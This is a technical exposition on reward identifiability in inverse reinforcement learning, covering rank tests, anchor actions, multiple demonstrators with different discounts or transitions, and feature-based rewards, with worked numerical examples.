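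The disabled-ant test has a similar weakness. Suppose the state of a running robot includes its distance x from the start in meters and its forward speed u, and the simulator updates speed and then position every 0.05 seconds. Let γ = 0.99. One possible reward is 0.05u per step, which gives the robot 1 for each meter it covers. Another is 0.01x per step, which rewards the robot for being far from the start.

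The two rewards differ by an invisible term, with w equal to minus the robot's previous position. Disabling two legs changes how fast the robot can run, but its position still changes by its speed times 0.05. Training on either reward would therefore produce the same behavior, whether or not the legs are disabled.

To tell the rewards apart, the observer needs a change that breaks the link between speed and position. Suppose the track is 100 meters long and the environment returns the robot to the start whenever it reaches the end. With the first reward, the robot runs lap after lap. With the second, it stops just before the end and stays there.

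## What to do when the environment does not determine the reward

When an environment fails the linking test or the rank test, more demonstrations of the same kind will not determine the reward. The observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations with a known deadline, or knowledge from outside the demonstrations. Without either, the observer can still make predictions that do not depend on the undetermined parts of the reward.

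### Add an action

The most direct remedy is to give the demonstrator a new choice. In the environment where S leads to A or B and both lead back to S, suppose the agent can now also stay in S. S becomes one of its own successors, so it is linked with A and B, and the new choice adds the equation

λ log [π(stay|S) / π(go to A|S)] = γ [V(S) − V(A)].

With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, the agent stays 43 percent of the time, goes to A 49 percent and goes to B 8 percent. An agent with the alternative rewards of 5, −3.5 and −5.5, which made the same choices as the true agent before the change, now stays 99.9 percent of the time.

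One new action in one state can merge at most two groups, so an environment with G groups needs at least G − 1 new actions.

With random transitions, a new action helps if it changes the average of the undetermined function w. In the gamble at even odds, action a leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each, and b leads to state 2. Suppose a third action c, available in at least one state, leads to state 1 with certainty. In that state,

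λ log [π(c)/π(b)] = γ [V(1) − V(2)].

The difference matrix gains the row (1, −1, 0), its rank rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is determined up to a constant. Adding an action that leads to each state with probability 1/3 would instead leave the rank at 1. That action has the same transition probabilities as choosing a two-thirds of the time and b one-third, so its log-odds depend on the same combination of values as before.

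This remedy requires control over the environment and a demonstrator who adapts to the change. If the demonstrator hasn't noticed that it can stay in S, its recorded behavior will make S look much worse than it is.

The new action must also have no reward of its own. Suppose the agent loses 1 each time it stays. The observer would attribute its reluctance to stay to a low value of S, and would overestimate the advantage of A over S by 2.1. The observer couldn't detect this mistake from the record, because the three choices in S give only two equations for two differences in V. Letting the agent stay in A as well would let the observer check for it. If staying has no reward of its own, the log-odds of staying in S over going to A and of staying in A over going to S add up to zero. If the agent loses 1 each time it stays, they add up to −2.

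### Known rewards in a few states

Sometimes the observer already knows part of the reward, for example because the demonstrator is paid for reaching certain states. If transitions are deterministic, w is constant within each linked group, so knowing V in one state of each group determines w everywhere.

Knowing the reward in one state of each group is also enough to determine the reward, including the constant. Let w be the difference between the observer's fitted value function and the true one, and take the group where |w| is largest. In this group's known state s, the change in reward, w(s) − γw(next), must be zero. The largest |w| therefore equals γ times |w| in some group, which is possible only if w is zero everywhere.

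The known states must be in different groups. An observer who knows that A has reward 1 and B has reward −1 still doesn't know the reward of S.

With random transitions, the observer can no longer use groups to choose the states in which to learn the reward. The rank test gives a list of reward changes that the choices can't reveal, and we add the constant change to that list. The observer needs to know the reward in enough states that the only combination of these changes equal to zero in all those states is the one that is zero everywhere. In the changing-weather example, one sunny state and one rainy state are enough.

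The choice of known state affects how much an error in its assumed reward changes the other rewards. In the maze with γ = 0.99, the state "done" is one group and all the squares form the other. If the observer knows that "done" has zero reward and assumes the same for ordinary squares, when their reward is actually −0.1, the observer will overestimate the reward at the goal by 10. If the observer instead assumes a reward at the goal that is wrong by 0.1, the rewards of ordinary squares are wrong by only 0.001.

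### An action with a known reward in every state

Economists usually rely on an anchor action, whose reward the observer knows in every state. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that knowing the anchor's reward determines the whole reward, including how it depends on the action. The anchor can be a different action in each state. In Kang's example, a bus company decides when to replace its engines, and the anchor is replacement, whose cost is known in advance.

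To see why this works, write k(s) for the known reward of the anchor action a_s. The identity linking choices to values becomes

V(s) = k(s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a_s) V(s').

This gives one equation per state, with V as the only unknown. Any two solutions differ by a function w that satisfies w(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a_s) w(s'). The right side is γ times an average of w, so the maximum of |w| is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, w must be zero, and V is unique. The reward formula from the first section then gives r(s,a) for every other action.

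The argument holds for any transitions, random or deterministic, linked or not. The state-only assumption is weaker in this respect. It requires only that the change w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') be the same for every action, which a non-constant w satisfies in many environments. An anchor requires the change to be zero for one action in each state, so w must be 0.

For example, suppose that an engine is either new or worn. Replacing it costs 2 and provides a new engine for the next period. Keeping it means having a worn engine in the next period. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the company replaces new engines 14.4 percent of the time and worn ones 55.3 percent. For a new engine, the equation is

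V(new) = −2 − log 0.144 + 0.9 V(new),

which gives V(new) ≈ −0.59. For a worn engine, V(worn) = −2 − log 0.553 + 0.9 V(new) ≈ −1.94. The reward for keeping an engine is then 1 if it is new and −1 if it is worn.

An anchor replaces the state-only assumption instead of adding to it, because if the reward depends only on the state, an observer who knows one action's reward in every state already knows the whole reward.

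Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. For the same reason, no record can show that it is wrong. If k is wrong by the same amount in every state, all rewards shift by that amount, which is harmless in an endless task. But an error that varies between states distorts the reward. Suppose that replacing a worn engine actually costs 3. The same choices then imply that the reward for keeping an engine is 1.9 when it is new and −1.1 when it is worn. Both versions fit the record perfectly, but they predict different behavior if the engines change. If new engines stopped wearing out, the company would replace a worn one 83 percent of the time according to the first version and 92 percent according to the second.

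### A second discount factor or a second environment

An observer who doesn't know any rewards can look for a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount or different transitions. This can also be the same demonstrator after conditions have changed. The two records imply two formulas for the same reward. Writing π', γ', T' and V' for the second demonstrator, we have

λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') = λ log π'(a|s) + V'(s) − γ' Σ_s' T'(s'|s,a) V'(s')

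for every state and action. This gives nk equations for 2n unknown values, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns.

Cao and colleagues give a condition for these equations to be enough. In their Definition 1, two environments are value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w'(s) − γ' Σ_s' T'(s'|s,a) w'(s')

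holds for all states and actions only when w or w' is constant. If one of them is constant, so is the other. By Theorem 2, the two demonstrators' choices then determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some reward explains both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a rank test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γT(a) and I − γ'T'(a) side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the resulting nk × 2n matrix has rank 2n − 1.

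The rank test is unreliable when the observer has only estimates of the transitions, so Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The true environments pass the test if the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix built from the estimates exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount, where k is the number of actions. With 4 actions, a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

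The condition held in all 100 randomly drawn pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the size used in an experiment by Cao and colleagues. The rank was 35 each time, which equals 2n − 1. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes slips to a random neighboring square, with slip rates of 0.2 for one demonstrator and 0.4 for the other. In both settings, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

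### When a second demonstrator does not help

It might seem that two demonstrators who plan over different horizons would reveal a lot even in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues show that they determine the reward exactly when the environment passes the rank test for state-only rewards. If T' = T, we can rearrange the equation above to

w(s) − w'(s) = Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) [γw(s') − γ'w'(s')].

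The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function in brackets must have the same average under every action. If the environment passes the rank test, this function is constant, and so are w and w' because the discounts differ. If the environment fails, the function can be non-constant, which makes w non-constant too. A second discount factor can therefore replace the state-only assumption, but the environment must still pass the rank test.

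An observer who assumes a state-only reward can sometimes determine more of it from choices recorded under a second discount. Suppose A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. With one discount γ, the observer can add c to r(A) and subtract γc from r(B) without changing the choices. A different discount would require subtracting a different amount from r(B), so only adding a constant to every state's reward fits both records. A second discount doesn't help in the environment with S, A and B, because the same changes leave the choices unaffected under every discount. These changes add one number to r(S) and another to both r(A) and r(B).

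A second set of transitions can leave the reward undetermined for the same reason. If the two actions in S swap destinations, the agent still alternates between S and either A or B, so the observer learns nothing new about r(S). But the swap does test the state-only assumption, because an agent that prefers A to B should now choose the other action.

No number of demonstrators can reveal a reward for something that none of them can influence. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the agent. In the weather example, adding agents from cities with different weather wouldn't help, because each makes the same choices whether or not it likes sunshine. The observer would need an agent who can choose between cities.

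### What two demonstrators must share

The method assumes that the demonstrators have the same reward. If the matrix has rank 2n − 1, there are n(k − 2) + 1 surplus equations for checking this. With two actions there is only one, so two agents with different rewards can easily pass the check. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the entropy model exactly, and they show that their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy term.

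The observer must also know both discounts. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study what happens otherwise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. If the observer assumes the wrong discounts, there may be no reward that fits, which at least alerts the observer to the error. But there may also be a reward that fits and is unique up to a constant, yet is wrong.

Experiments in three small environments tested assumed discounts in steps of 0.01. With three demonstrators, a reward that fit their behavior existed only for the true discounts. With two demonstrators in the smallest environment, every pair of discounts tested had exactly one fitting reward, and about 40 percent of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks. A third demonstrator is therefore worth having when the discounts are uncertain.

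Demonstrators without an entropy bonus provide less information, but varying the environment also helps with them. According to Cao and colleagues, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor by watching such a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments. The scale remains unknown because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. A soft-optimal demonstrator with a known λ reveals the scale through how often it chooses less attractive actions.

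### A few known features

If the observer knows which properties of a state matter to the agent, the reward has fewer unknowns. Suppose that r(s) = θ_1 φ_1(s) + … + θ_d φ_d(s), where the features φ_i are known and the weights θ_i are not. A feature might be the distance to a goal or the type of ground on a square. The weights are determined if adding any combination of the features to the reward, with weights not all zero, would change the agent's policy in the environment.

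The observer can test this with a small matrix:

1. Pick a reference action a0 and compute, for each feature, its discounted total h_i(s) if the agent always takes a0.
2. Multiply each h_i by the stacked difference matrix ΔT from the rank test.
3. Put the d resulting columns together. If they are linearly independent, the observer can recover every weight.

If some combination of the features is constant, the rank can reach at most d − 1, and a rank of d − 1 again determines the reward up to a constant. This extends the earlier check for a single reward term to several features.

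On the chessboard grid, the reward changes that don't affect behavior have one value on all white squares and another on all black ones. Distance to a goal doesn't follow this pattern, so its weight is determined. In the earlier example of a running robot with speed u and distance x from the start, the rewards 0.05u and 0.01x led to the same behavior. The environment therefore determines the weight of either feature when it is used alone, but not the weights of both when they are used together.

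Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have a similar test for tasks with a fixed number of steps, based on how the best attainable total of reward and entropy curves as the weights change. Two sets of weights produce the same behavior exactly when their difference lies in a direction with no curvature. The observer can compute the curvature at any one set of weights and, if some directions have none, estimate only the combinations of weights that affect behavior.

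Features can also help when the state contains something that the agent can't influence. Rolland and colleagues study a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes randomly. The model has 400 states, and two demonstrators with different productivity risk give a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. They then assume that the reward combines three features, which are sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The matrix then has 803 columns, 400 for each value function and 3 for the weights, and its rank is 803, so the observer can recover the reward exactly. This includes the constant, because no nonzero combination of the features is constant.

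Using few features also makes the model easier to reject. With 100 states and two actions, a state-only reward may have only one surplus condition to satisfy, but a reward with five features whose weights are all determined has 95. These conditions can't reveal every mistake, however. If the robot wants to be far from the start and the observer allows only a reward for speed, the model fits perfectly even though the inferred reward is wrong.

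When the reward may change over time, the observer may not know the features. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards that change rarely, and also consider rewards that combine a few features at every step.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

If none of these remedies is available, the observer can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations. Some predictions are the same for all of them. For example, in the environment with S, A and B, the undetermined amounts can't affect the agent's choices as long as it alternates between S and the other two states.

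Any new environment that keeps the alternation is therefore safe. Suppose the action that used to lead to A now leads to B 30 percent of the time. The log-odds of this action over the other are 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.26, so every reward in the set predicts that the agent chooses it 78 percent of the time. A new environment is not safe if the agent can stay in S or move between A and B, because the agent then controls how often it collects the undetermined amounts.

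For any other pair of environments, the observer can check whether the new one is safe as follows:

1. Use the rank test to list the reward changes that are invisible in the old environment.
2. Compute the discounted total of each change in the new environment under any fixed policy.
3. Check that, in every state, this total has the same average over next states under every action.

If all the changes pass, all the fitting rewards predict the same choices. If one is not, some of them disagree.

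Rolland and colleagues give a corresponding test for two demonstrators and rewards that may depend on actions. They add the equations for a third demonstrator in the new environment, which brings n new unknowns. If the rank rises by exactly n, the third demonstrator would add no information about the reward, so the rewards that fit the first two already predict the right behavior. If the rank rises by more than n, at least one of those rewards leads to a worse policy.

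They used this test on a grid with random wind, where a state is a square together with a wind direction. The agent can't influence the wind, so the reward is never fully determined. But after four demonstrators with different wind distributions, adding a fifth did not narrow the reward further, and the recovered reward was enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind distribution. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. In the investment model without features, the rewards that fit two companies, whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, also predicted the behavior of a company whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6.

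When the new environment isn't safe, a small piece of outside knowledge may still be enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the agent can now stay in S. If we ignore the entropy bonus, staying forever is better than alternating between S and A exactly when S has a higher reward than A. An observer who knows which of the two states has the higher reward can predict the agent's plan without knowing the size of the difference.

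All of this assumes that the true reward is in the set. If the agent in S likes the action that leads to A, rather than A itself, swapping the two destinations gives an environment that passes the check but in which every state-only reward that fits predicts the wrong choice.
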